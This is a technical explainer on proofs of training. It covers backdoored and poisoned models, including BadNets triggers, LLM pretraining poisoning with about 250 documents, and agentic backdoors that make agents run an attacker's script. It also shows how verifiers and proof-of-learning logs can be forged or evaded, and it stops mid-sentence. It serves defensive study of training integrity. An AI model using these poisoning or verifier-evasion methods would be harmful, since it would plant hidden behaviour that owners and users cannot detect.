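# Proofs of training and their limits: how verifier errors weaken defences against poisoned models

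## Outsourced training, poisoned updates and the idea of a training proof

A proof of training is a procedure for checking that another party trained a machine-learning model on the data, in the order, with the code and from the starting point it declared. Such checks are needed because people who want a model often do not own the computers required to train it. There are several kinds of procedure, and those that require less computation sometimes reject honest work and sometimes accept tampered work. Any defence against tampering that relies on such a check inherits its errors.

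A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on labelled examples. A bank may want a network to read handwritten digits on cheques, but have only the labelled images and no suitable hardware. It sends the images, the network's design and instructions to an outside company, which returns a file of weights some days later. The bank is the owner of the model, and the company is the trainer.

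The file is a long list of numbers, and the bank cannot tell from it which images the company used or whether the company followed the instructions. Training a second copy to compare would not answer these questions either, because repeated runs with identical code and data can give different weights, as Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*.

Companies openly sell arrangements like the bank's. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service in which customers supply the data and training code while the company runs the machines, and Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a similar division of work. An owner can also use machines contributed by strangers. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report training a language model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them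 with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times.

### One step of training

The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent. At each step the trainer draws a batch, a small sample of the training examples, and changes the weights a little so that the network does better on it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights before step t, and Bₜ for the batch. The loss L measures how far the network's answers on the batch are from the correct labels. Its gradient ∇L lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. The learning rate η scales the change. If a weight is 0.50, its entry in the gradient is 0.20 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new value is 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.48. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. If the bank has 60,000 images and asks for batches of 100 and ten epochs,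 the company must take 600 steps per epoch and 6,000 in all.

Large language models need more bookkeeping. Their trainers use an optimiser such as AdamW, which keeps running averages of earlier gradients and adjusts each change accordingly. Those averages make up the optimiser state, s. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, therefore describe a step as a function f that takes weights, optimiser state and data and returns new weights and a new state. In the notation above:

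(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = f(θₜ, sₜ, Bₜ)

Training also involves randomness, since trainers usually start from random weights and shuffle the examples. A computer generates the random-looking numbers for both steps from a seed, and reusing the seed reproduces the same numbers.

During a long run the trainer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intermediate points. For somebody else to resume from a checkpoint, it must hold more than weights. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, adds the number of steps taken so far and, where necessary, the state of the random-number generator. With an optimiser like AdamW, the checkpoint also needs the optimiser state. Checkpoints, data order, seeds, settings and code together form the training transcript, which in principle lets an outsider repeat any stretch of the run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud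 (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that hardware noise keeps any two runs from ending in exactly the same weights, so the transcript does not fully determine the outcome, although Berghoff treats it as doing so. Much of the trouble with training proofs starts from this small discrepancy.

### Backdoors and poisoned updates

A dishonest company could give the bank a network that reads cheques well but misreads any that carry a particular mark. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built such networks with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy (a spot that is always dark in the originals) and gave the copies a wrong label. Then they trained the network on the originals and the copies together. If every altered 1 is labelled 7, the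 finished network still reads an ordinary 1 correctly but reads a 1 with the bright pixel as a 7. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pixel is its trigger.

The attack changes only Bₜ in the formula for a training step. The gradient from a batch with altered images still improves digit recognition, but it also pushes the weights towards classifying images with a bright corner pixel as a 7. A step computed from such a batch is a poisoned update. The term also covers a step whose result the trainer edits directly, since whoever controls the machines can write any numbers into the weights. Gu and colleagues let their attacker use both methods and change settings such as the learning rate.

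The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs to which the network gives the attacker's label. Gu and colleagues tried the single-pixel trigger with all 90 pairings of true and false digit, and the attack success rate was at least 99.91% for every pairing.

Authors calculate the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that carry the poison, from different totals, so a percentage can mislead if the total isn't stated. Gu and colleagues count poisoned images as a fraction of the training set, and found that 10% was enough on the digits. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, count them as a fraction of the attacker's own batch. If the bank's trainer poisons half of each batch in 60 of the 6,000 steps, the rate is 50% within those batches but 0.5% over the whole run, a hundredfold difference.

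### Why ordinary tests miss the backdoor

The bank will test the network on images it has held back. In the digit experiments, the clean network had an accuracy of 99.5%. The networks with a single-pixel backdoor had error rates on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points higher, or 17 extra mistakes in 10,000, and some made slightly fewer mistakes than the clean network. The results for road signs were similar. A sign detector with a backdoor triggered by a yellow square averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for the clean detector, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs.

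A benchmark score is an average over inputs that somebody chose without knowing the trigger. If no test image has a bright corner pixel, the score doesn't measure how the network responds to one. A more crudely sabotaged network, such as one that misread every 1, would fail the bank's test at once.

The bank would have trouble searching for the trigger. There are about 15.6 billion ways to place just four bright pixels in a 28-by-28 image, and a trigger could also use shades of grey or take another form. A clever search need not try them all, because near misses may also set off the backdoor, but the bank does not know what kind of trigger to look for, or whether there is one. For the same reason, Berghoff thinks tests after training are highly unlikely to reveal carefully made poison.

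Scoring contributions as they arrive has the same problem. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion weights in a run that anyone with the hardware could join. A validator program sampled the contributions and measured how much each one lowered the loss on small batches of text. This is a sensible way to find contributors who do no useful work, but a contribution that lowers the loss on ordinary text and also plants a backdoor could still earn a good score.

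Making the test result unforgeable does little to expose a backdoor. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a trainer can prove that a fixed set of weights reaches a stated score on text that an auditor picks afterwards. This prevents the trainer from lying about the score or tuning the model to the test, but the auditor will still miss the backdoor unless the chosen text happens to contain the trigger.

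### What a training proof has to do

A proof of training looks instead at the steps that produced the weights. It is a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages, between the trainer and a verifier, who may be the owner, an outside auditor or a program. The trainer claims that certain weights result from a declared recipe and supplies evidence. The verifier examines the evidence and accepts or rejects the claim. ("Proof" is a generous word for some of these protocols, which give statistical evidence and nothing stronger.)

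Choi and colleagues formally define a training proof for claims about training data. The verifier must accept an honest trainer's claim with probability at least 1 − δ₁, and must reject a false claim with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever attack the trainer can feasibly compute. Both δ₁ and δ₂ should be far below one half. The earlier *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) aims more narrowly to show that somebody did the work of training.

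A verifier has what cryptographers call completeness if it accepts honest runs, and soundness if it rejects dishonest ones. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. A sound verifier has to catch every kind of departure from the recipe. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists swapping in a forbidden training example, skipping or reordering updates, and changing the settings. Any of these could help the bank's dishonest trainer.

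Protocols differ widely in the strength of their guarantees. Liu and Sharma prove that every honest run passes their check, and they bound the probability that a dishonest run passes, based on how many invalid steps it contains. Liang and colleagues require that a false claim pass with only negligible probability. Choi and colleagues call their tests heuristic and do not claim that they are provably robust.

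Completeness and soundness describe a verifier's verdict on a whole claim. Many verifiers reach that verdict by checking single steps, and each check has four possible outcomes. A "positive" means that the check raised an alarm, as in medical testing.

| | Verifier accepts the step | Verifier rejects the step |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest step** | Correct acceptance, rate 1 − a | False positive (false rejection), rate a |
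| **Dishonest step** | False negative (miss), rate 1 − d | Correct detection, rate d |

False positives quickly damage completeness. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects one honest step in a thousand, checks 1,000 steps and throws out the run after a single rejection. If the errors are independent, an honest run passes with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. No trainer would accept those odds, so the verifier has to be more lenient. When it compares recomputed weights with recorded ones, it must widen its tolerance, the largest difference it will accept. A wider tolerance leaves more room for tampering, which lowers the detection rate d and damages soundness. Choi and colleagues describe their replay threshold as a trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

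The rates in the table apply only to steps that the verifier checks. Because checking takes substantial resources, the verifier may check only a share of the steps, called the audit rate v. If v is 10% and d is 90%, the verifier rejects a given dishonest step with probability 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Seddik and colleagues design a defence around sparse checks. In their design, the owner assigns each training step to one trainer from a pool and calls the verifier only occasionally. They treat the verifier as an oracle, a black box that uses resources to return a verdict. They do not specify how the verifier works, though d depends on it.

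### Commitments and Merkle trees

A verifier needs a record that the trainer cannot change unnoticed. The usual tool is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. The model project CrowdGPT, for example, publishes SHA-256 fingerprints of its starting weights so that anyone who downloads a copy can check it. When a trainer hands over a fingerprint to fix data or weights before the verifier asks about them, that fingerprint is called a commitment.

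A Merkle tree, or hash tree, commits the trainer to a large collection with a single fingerprint. The bank's trainer would hash each of the 6,000 batches, hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one fingerprint, the root, remains. To show later that a batch belongs to the collection, the trainer presents the batch and the neighbouring fingerprint at each level of the tree. The verifier recomputes the path upwards and compares the result with the root. For 6,000 batches, this takes 13 neighbouring fingerprints, or 416 bytes, regardless of the size of the images.

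The trainer has to commit before learning which parts of the run the verifier will check. Otherwise, as Berghoff warns, an attacker could tamper only with the parts that won't be checked.

### Four families of protocol

Training is harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, it runs for a long time, carries state from step to step and often involves randomness. Protocols handle this in four main ways:

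- **Replay:** the verifier re-runs recorded training steps and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.
- **Dispute game:** two parties who ran the same job and disagree about the result narrow their disagreement to one small operation, which a referee recomputes.
- **Cryptographic proof:** the trainer produces a mathematical certificate that the verifier can check without repeating the training and, in "zero-knowledge" versions, without seeing the private data or weights.
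- **Trusted hardware:** a security chip or protected processor in the trainer's machine records which software ran and signs a statement that ties the declared inputs to the resulting weights.

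## What a valid training proof establishes and what it leaves open

All four kinds of protocol aim to certify that the final weights result from running specific code with specific settings, starting weights and randomness, on specific data in a specific order. For the bank's 6,000-step run, this claim amounts to 6,000 equations of the form (θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = f(θₜ, sₜ, Bₜ), each starting from the output of the one before it. The trainer commits to every item in the claim.

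Checking the equations alone is not enough, because a trainer could declare the finished, backdoored weights as the starting weights and report a run that barely changes them. Every equation would hold, but the record would omit the data that actually shaped the model. Choi and colleagues therefore ask for two properties. Faithfulness means that the recorded checkpoints came from training on the declared data. Uniqueness means that the trainer cannot, even with a great deal of time, find a second dataset that would lead to the same final weights through honest training. To get uniqueness, the verifier must restrict which starting weights and data orders it accepts.

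With a valid proof, the bank can learn several things that it could not learn from the weights. It knows which data went into the model and can check whether a particular record was used. It knows how much computation the run took, since 6,000 steps on batches of 100 images involve a known amount of arithmetic, but the proof doesn't cover other attempts that the trainer may have run and discarded. The bank also knows that the trainer took no undeclared steps, because each step starts from the weights and optimiser state that the previous step produced, which leaves no gap for an extra batch or a hand edit.

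This makes it hard for a company to plant the bright-pixel backdoor. If it declares the altered images, the data's fingerprint no longer matches that of the bank's own copy. If it trains on them without declaring them, at least one equation fails.

A valid training proof establishes how the weights were produced, but it doesn't guarantee the behaviour the bank cares about. Even a verifier that never errs will accept a network that was trained exactly as claimed using bad data or a bad procedure.

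### Poison in the declared data

The bank may have bought its images from a contractor who had already tampered with them. Language models are more exposed to tampering, because developers collect much of the training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In either case, the trainer can follow the recipe exactly and produce a valid proof.

A small number of poisoned documents can be enough to backdoor a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output (a gauge of how improbable the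 text is) and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. They saw no successful attack with 100 documents. With 250, the attack worked at every model size, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training.

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens (words or fragments of words), compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. A supplier could therefore keep a promise that at most 0.001% of the data is bad and still include about six times as much poison as it took to compromise the largest model.

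The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. In another set of runs, the model needed somewhat more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when many of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues therefore suspected that an attack needs a certain number of poisoned training steps as well as enough poisoned examples.

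Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, says the finding applies only to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The study did not establish whether such backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested whether backdoors survive clean post-training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. When a request mentioned a certain kind of file path, the backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. The attack succeeded on 92.7% of triggered prompts for a model with 4 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion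 and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. These figures are higher than the success rate of a single attempt, because a prompt counts if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. The amount of poisoned text was also large, at about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents. Some attacks still succeeded when only 0.0005% of the corpus, or about 500,000 tokens, was poisoned. On ordinary benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% before post-training, and the clean one 58.3%.

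A perfect verifier would accept all of these models if the trainer declared the poisoned corpus. Someone therefore has to trace where each document came from and filter out suspicious ones before the trainer commits to the data. Filtering is difficult here because the most effective poison that Hu and colleagues tried was ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix, with no distinctive format to search for.

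### Proving what was in the training set

Sun and Zhang (2023) claim in *PoT* that a trainer can prove its dataset is free from poisoning attacks without revealing the data. Their proposal combines several proofs, some of which support this claim much more strongly than others.

The part they tested lets an outsider ask whether a given record was in the training set. To prove that it was, the trainer presents the path from the record's fingerprint to the root of a Merkle tree, as with the bank's batches. To prove that it wasn't, the trainer can use a tree in which each record's fingerprint determines its position, and show that the missing record's position is empty. Such a tree can have up to one level per bit of the fingerprint, or 256 levels for SHA-256, and the reported proof sizes fit that design.

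The test used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Proving that ten images were present required 2,530 fingerprints, which the verifier checked in 79 milliseconds. Proving that ten were absent required 147 fingerprints, which it checked in about one millisecond. The answers were always right, whereas the best statistical method for guessing from a model's behaviour whether an image was in its training data reached 63.7% accuracy.

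These answers cover only exact copies. A trainer who changes one pixel of a photograph can truthfully prove that the original was not in the training data. The bank could confirm that a known list of bad images was left out, but an owner who fears poisoned data they cannot identify has no list to check.

Commitments are most useful against a dishonest trainer when the bank holds its own copy of the images. The bank can then compute the root of the tree itself, and a match shows that the trainer committed to exactly those images. Together with a valid training proof, this rules out images that the trainer added or altered. This check doesn't help if the bank's own copy already contained the poison.

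For that problem, Sun and Zhang rely on a separate proof of data quality. The trainer proves in zero knowledge that it correctly applied statistical tests and cleaning methods to the committed data, and a trusted verifier, such as a government agency, endorses the result. This establishes that the data passed a particular test. The proof is still valid if the test misses some poison, so "free from poisoning" is too strong a description of what the protocol proves. Their experiments cover only membership, so they give no detection rate for the quality tests. A test that compared averages over the whole training text of the 13-billion-weight model would have to detect a change in fewer than two tokens per million. Testing documents one by one avoids this dilution, but the test must then be able to distinguish poisoned documents from clean ones.

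### A harmful order of clean data

Clean data can also plant a backdoor if the trainer controls how it is arranged into batches. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, changed no images or labels. Feeding the same batches in a harmful order cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, which an owner would probably notice.

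The backdoor version of the attack used batches of natural images whose combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned batch. The trigger worked 91% of the time (±13 percentage points) when the attacker could see the model during training, and 68% (±19) when the attacker could not. A conventional attack with altered images worked 99% of the time.

A transcript that truthfully listed these batches would pass, so the owner has to prevent the trainer from choosing the order. Choi and colleagues derive the order from a random seed that depends on a fingerprint of the dataset. The verifier must then also check that the declared order matches the one derived from the seed.

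### Tampered randomness and starting weights

A trainer can also cheat by tampering with the random numbers used in training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a simple type of network with one hidden layer. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and fits only the output layer to the data. The paper proves that a trainer who follows the prescribed algorithm and uses the prescribed data can still plant a backdoor by tampering with the random draw, and that no efficient test can detect it, even given the weights and training data. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can then flip the network's answer by slightly altering any input.

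The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of problem for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that a client who demands proof that the trainer ran the exact algorithm on the exact data may still receive a backdoored model if nobody certified the randomness.

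It is less clear how far this result applies in practice. Trainers usually go on adjusting all the weights after the random start, and the theorem does not show that the backdoor would survive this. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also object that, in the lattice-based version, somebody without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the ones the key provides. The backdoor may therefore give its owner no special power, even if it is impossible to detect.

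Their own theorem removes that weakness and extends to deep networks, under three conditions. The first layer must be random, compress the input, and stay fixed during training. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are. Again, the trainer departs from honest training only in how it draws the first layer's random weights. With the secret key, the attacker can turn any input into a different one that the network treats as almost the same. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody can efficiently find such pairs without the key. The key does not let the attacker choose the network's output.

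In this case even a tester with unlimited computing power can learn little from the weights. If the first layer turns n input numbers into m outputs, the best possible test beats guessing by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 1% for a layer that compresses a million numbers into 100. In the demonstration that Bogdanov and colleagues ran on small pictures of clothing, n was 784 and m was 256, which gives 57%. The theorem guarantees little concealment at that size, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure to future work.

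Both attacks depend on the trainer's freedom to choose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to remove this freedom: the verifier supplies the numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. The same methods work for random starting weights. If the run starts from an existing model instead, the owner needs a training proof for that model too, since a backdoor in it could carry over.

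Certified randomness has a further benefit, which follows from a result in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) about backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on a certain number of these examples makes a network respond to triggers it has never seen, then the training procedure has learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

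Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights gave similar results. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's models classified new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule came from a hard cryptographic problem, accuracy was near 50% for both, about what guessing would achieve.

Kaneko assumes a defender who can see all the weights and already has representative examples, correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers. A bank with no suspicions has no such examples, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will find the backdoor. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with randomness, edit weights or tailor the training inputs to a secret key. A training proof with certified randomness blocks the first two, leaving the attacker to manipulate the data. A backdoor introduced through labels alone cannot have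 cryptographic protection, but the theorem doesn't rule out such protection for one that uses tailored inputs.

### Flawed code and a swapped model

The declared code may be malicious. Suppose the company supplies a data-loading routine that brightens the corner pixel of some images and changes their labels as it reads them. The files on disk still match the bank's fingerprints and every step follows the declared code, so the proof is valid. Someone still has to read the code to look for such changes, and the commitment fixes which code they have to read.

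"The code" must also include the software that handles the training data. Shumailov and colleagues note that an attacker could interfere with the data from the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the sampling software. A verifier who repeats the training steps on a clean machine would get different weights and notice, but one who installs the same compromised library would not. Checking the code is easier if the owner chooses standard, published code and sets every option itself. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the owner's position much harder if it hires the trainer for its expertise and so lets it design the training procedure.

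A company could also train honestly, prove it, and then deliver a different model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can add a backdoor to any finished classifier without its training data. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody without the attacker's secret key can efficiently find an input on which the two versions disagree. A few rounds of extra training on clean data may not remove the backdoor, because the attacker can build the network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

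Yet the bank can easily close this gap if it receives the model as a file. It computes the file's fingerprint and compares it with the trainer's final commitment. That commitment must cover the network's design as well as its weights, since the backdoor may sit in added parts. If the company compresses the model before delivery, it must prove that step too. If the company keeps the model and only answers queries, the bank has no file to check, so it needs either a proof for each answer or trusted hardware that reports which model is running.

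### Three ways to accept a bad model

A verifier can accept a bad model because the proof's claim did not cover the deviation, because the verifier never checked the bad step, or because it checked the step and missed the problem.

The claim that a valid training proof establishes does not cover poison in the owner's data, or tampered random numbers if the claim does not restrict them. Checking more training steps, or checking them more carefully, does not detect either problem, because every step is correct. To detect them, the owner has to widen the claim or inspect the inputs.

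A verifier that re-runs only part of the training can miss tampering in the rest. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of an 18,000-step run, dividing it into 18 segments. If a trainer secretly adds data to one segment and the verifier re-runs two segments chosen at random, the verifier has a 16/18 (89%) chance of missing the tampered one. A large jump in the weights can help the verifier find the right segment, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would not detect a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

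A verifier can miss tampering that changes the weights too little to stand out. Choi and colleagues list small edits to the weights, which an attacker could use to insert a backdoor, among the attacks their protocol cannot detect.

For a dishonest step inside the claim, the audit rate v and the detection rate d give the probability of acceptance:

P(accept) = (1 − v) + v(1 − d) = 1 − vd

The term 1 − v is the chance that the verifier never checks the step, and v(1 − d) is the chance that it checks the step but wrongly accepts it. With v at 10% and d at 90%, as before, these are 90% and 1%, for a total of 91%. A flawless check would lower the total only to 90%, while doubling the audit rate would lower it to 82%. If the verifier checks every step, the step still passes 10% of the time, and only a better check can reduce that.

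## Checking by replaying recorded training steps

Replaying a training step is the most direct way to check it, and Jia and colleagues built proof-of-learning on this method for two uses. A company whose model has been stolen could produce its training log to show who made the model. An owner who spreads a training run over other people's machines could check that each worker did its share correctly. Most of the security analysis concerns the first use, where the opponent is a thief who wants to produce a convincing log with less work than training would take.

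### What the trainer logs and the verifier replays

The training log includes the weights saved every k steps and a fingerprint of the examples in each batch. The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes a time-stamped record. This stops a thief from presenting a copy as an earlier original.

The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have drawn them at random, the verifier runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far the values in each layer depart from the declared distribution. The test can detect even brief training. On average, one of Jia and colleagues' networks failed it after seven training steps, and another failed after a single step. The test would not expose the tampered random draws that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because those pass every efficient test. If the run started from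 an existing model, the trainer must supply that model's log too, and the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest trainer grows with each log in the chain. A verifier that accepts each honest log with probability 95% accepts an honest chain of ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Next, the verifier computes how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. In every epoch it picks the Q intervals with the largest movements and replays them. An interval passes if

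‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ε

where θ is the recorded checkpoint at the end of the interval, θ′ is the recomputed one, and ε is the tolerance. The bars stand for a distance, usually the square root of the summed squared differences between matching weights.

The tolerance has to be larger than the hardware noise but smaller than the distance between two networks trained separately for the same task. Jia and colleagues measured replay error as a fraction of that distance. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, replaying a single step on CIFAR-10 gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating all 78,000 steps from the same start, with the same batches, gave 0.955, so an honest repeat of the whole run ended almost as far from the original as a separately trained network would. Software settings that make the arithmetic more predictable only reduced this to 0.569, and they slowed training and lowered accuracy by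 more than a percentage point. The verifier therefore has to restart often from recorded checkpoints, because longer intervals need a wider tolerance, which also lets larger deviations by an attacker pass.

### Storage and computing costs

Short intervals need more storage, and long ones need more replay. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which take up 1.08 MB at four bytes each. For the run of 200 epochs with 390 steps each, replaying one interval per epoch gives these costs:

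| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Steps replayed | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,800 | 8.4 GB | 2,000 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 780 | 0.84 GB | 20,000 | 26% |
| 390 | 200 | 0.22 GB | 78,000 | 100% |

Jia and colleagues found that one checkpoint per epoch, which many trainers save anyway, kept the replay error well below 1. But each epoch then contains only one interval, so replaying the largest interval in each epoch means replaying the entire run. Saving a checkpoint every ten steps avoids this but takes 39 times the storage. Rounding the saved weights to two bytes each halves the storage. The amount is manageable for a small classifier, but a single checkpoint of a model with 8.6 billion four-byte weights takes 34 GB, excluding the optimiser state. A verifier could save computation by replaying only the last layers of a network, but this would leave the other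 layers unchecked.

Replaying even a small share of the steps eventually reveals nearly all the training data to the verifier. If the verifier replays one ten-step interval from the 390 steps in each epoch, a given image has a 2.6% chance of being in that interval. Over 200 epochs, the chance that the image is replayed at least once is 1 − (1 − 10/390)²⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

### Why forging a log seemed as costly as training

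Suppose a thief has the final weights and the training data but no log. One option is to work backwards, finding for each checkpoint the weights that would have led to it:

θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ) = θₜ₊₁

Testing even one candidate for θₜ requires computing a gradient, which is the main computation in an ordinary training step. Going back 78,000 steps would therefore take at least as much computation as training forwards. The thief would also have to arrive at weights that look randomly initialised. When Jia and colleagues worked backwards through all 50 steps of a network's training, the weights they reached fell far short of passing the randomness test.

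A thief could also train a new network briefly and splice its log onto the stolen model. The splice leaves a jump about as large as the distance between unrelated networks, and the verifier checks the largest movements first to find it. Replaying 200 randomly chosen steps instead would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump.

Jia and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that working backwards always takes as much computation as training. Even if the conjecture is true, it applies only to thieves who reconstruct genuine training steps. A thief just needs a log that the verifier accepts, and the verifier accepts some logs that no honest run would produce because it tolerates small differences.

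### How cheap forgeries became

The first counterexample came in the same year. Jia and colleagues had allowed the claimant to alter the training data, and *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a claimant could use this freedom to forge passing logs with less computation than training requires. On CIFAR-10, the forged logs needed a little over 1,000 steps to pass. By the paper's count, 1,000 forged steps take 31,000 gradient computations, about 40% of the 78,000 in the honest run. The forgeries also worked when the forger and the honest trainer shared no images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the forgeries depended on the verifier not knowing the dataset beforehand, since it could otherwise notice the altered data.

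Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, agreed that the protocol was insecure but objected to this demonstration because Zhang and colleagues had let the forger set the interval length, which is the verifier's decision, and had paired long intervals with a loose tolerance. When Fang and colleagues made both the interval and the tolerance ten times smaller on CIFAR-100, the forgery stopped working. They then found two forgeries that took much less computation and did not need such favourable settings.

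One of these attacks exploits the assumption that a single fixed tolerance suits every step of a run. It passed even when the verifier replayed every interval. According to Fang and colleagues, it requires one forward pass per interval, roughly the work of running the network once without training it. An honest training step takes as much work as about three forward passes, so an honest interval of 100 steps takes as much as about 300. At that interval length, forging the log takes about 0.3% of the work of training, and far less than the verifier needs to check it.

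The other forgery exploits the assumption that if the largest updates are valid, the rest are too. A forger who knows the selection rule can control which updates the verifier picks. In the experiments, the verifier replayed five updates per epoch, found all five valid, and never checked the invalid ones. Jia and colleagues had foreseen this problem and suggested also replaying some random intervals, but random replays only help if the tolerance is tight enough to expose an invalid update.

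Fang and colleagues also tried a tolerance that scales with the size of the update, requiring the recorded and recomputed updates to differ by less than the length of either. This stopped every forgery known at the time, but it is still a loose check for an owner who fears tampering. Two updates that meet this requirement can point up to 60 degrees apart, so a recorded update could differ noticeably in direction from the one honest training would produce and still pass.

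### Why nobody can yet prove the protocol secure

A proof of security would need answers to unsettled questions about neural networks, including how to set the tolerance. Fang and colleagues prove that for any chosen false rejection rate there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it. Given a distribution of forged updates, there is also a largest tolerance that keeps the miss rate below a chosen limit. If the first tolerance is larger than the second, no tolerance meets both requirements. Nobody knows how to calculate the best tolerance, because the noise varies with the hardware, the software and the stage of training, and there is no accurate model of this variation.

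Replaying only some updates is safe only if their validity guarantees that the rest are valid. To choose those updates, the verifier must know which ones were essential for reaching the final weights, and optimisation research has no general way to determine this.

The claim about computation depends on whether knowing where a run ends reduces the computation needed to find a genuine path there. Some simple models have a loss with a single lowest point, where every completed run ends. A neural network's loss has many low points, with many paths to each. Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly with different random starts and data orders. The final weights were 71.5 units apart on average, although each set was only about 55.5 units from zero. They also tested the update from each training image separately on a forger's network, and none moved it closer to the stolen model.

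These results suggest that a fully valid forgery requiring little computation would be hard to find, but they don't rule one out. Fang and colleagues expect that finding one, or proving that none exists, would take an advance in learning theory. In the meantime, they recommend relying more on cryptography, in particular by making the trainer commit to all the data before verification starts.

### Fixing the random seed in advance

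Proof-of-learning only has to resist forgers who use less compute than the honest trainer did. Choi and colleagues drop that limit in their proof-of-training-data, which suits the bank better because a trainer who wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to use more.

In this protocol, the seed that fixes the data order also fixes the starting weights. The trainer computes it from the dataset:

s = H(H(x₁) ∥ H(x₂) ∥ … ∥ H(xₙ) ∥ r)

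Here H is a hash function, x₁ to xₙ are the training examples, ∥ joins fingerprints end to end, and r is a 32-bit number. Any change to the data produces an unrelated seed, so the trainer cannot tailor an example to the weights the model will have when it trains on that example. A verifier who has the fingerprints can recompute the seed.

The trainer chooses r so that it can run several experiments on the same data. This gives it about 4.3 billion possible seeds, so a patient trainer could try many and keep a favourable one. An owner could prevent this by choosing r itself after the trainer has committed to the data.

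### Testing for recent memories

The verifier also needs evidence that the trainer really used the declared data, preferably without replaying the whole run. Choi and colleagues found that language models briefly memorise what they have just been trained on. They measure this for an example x as

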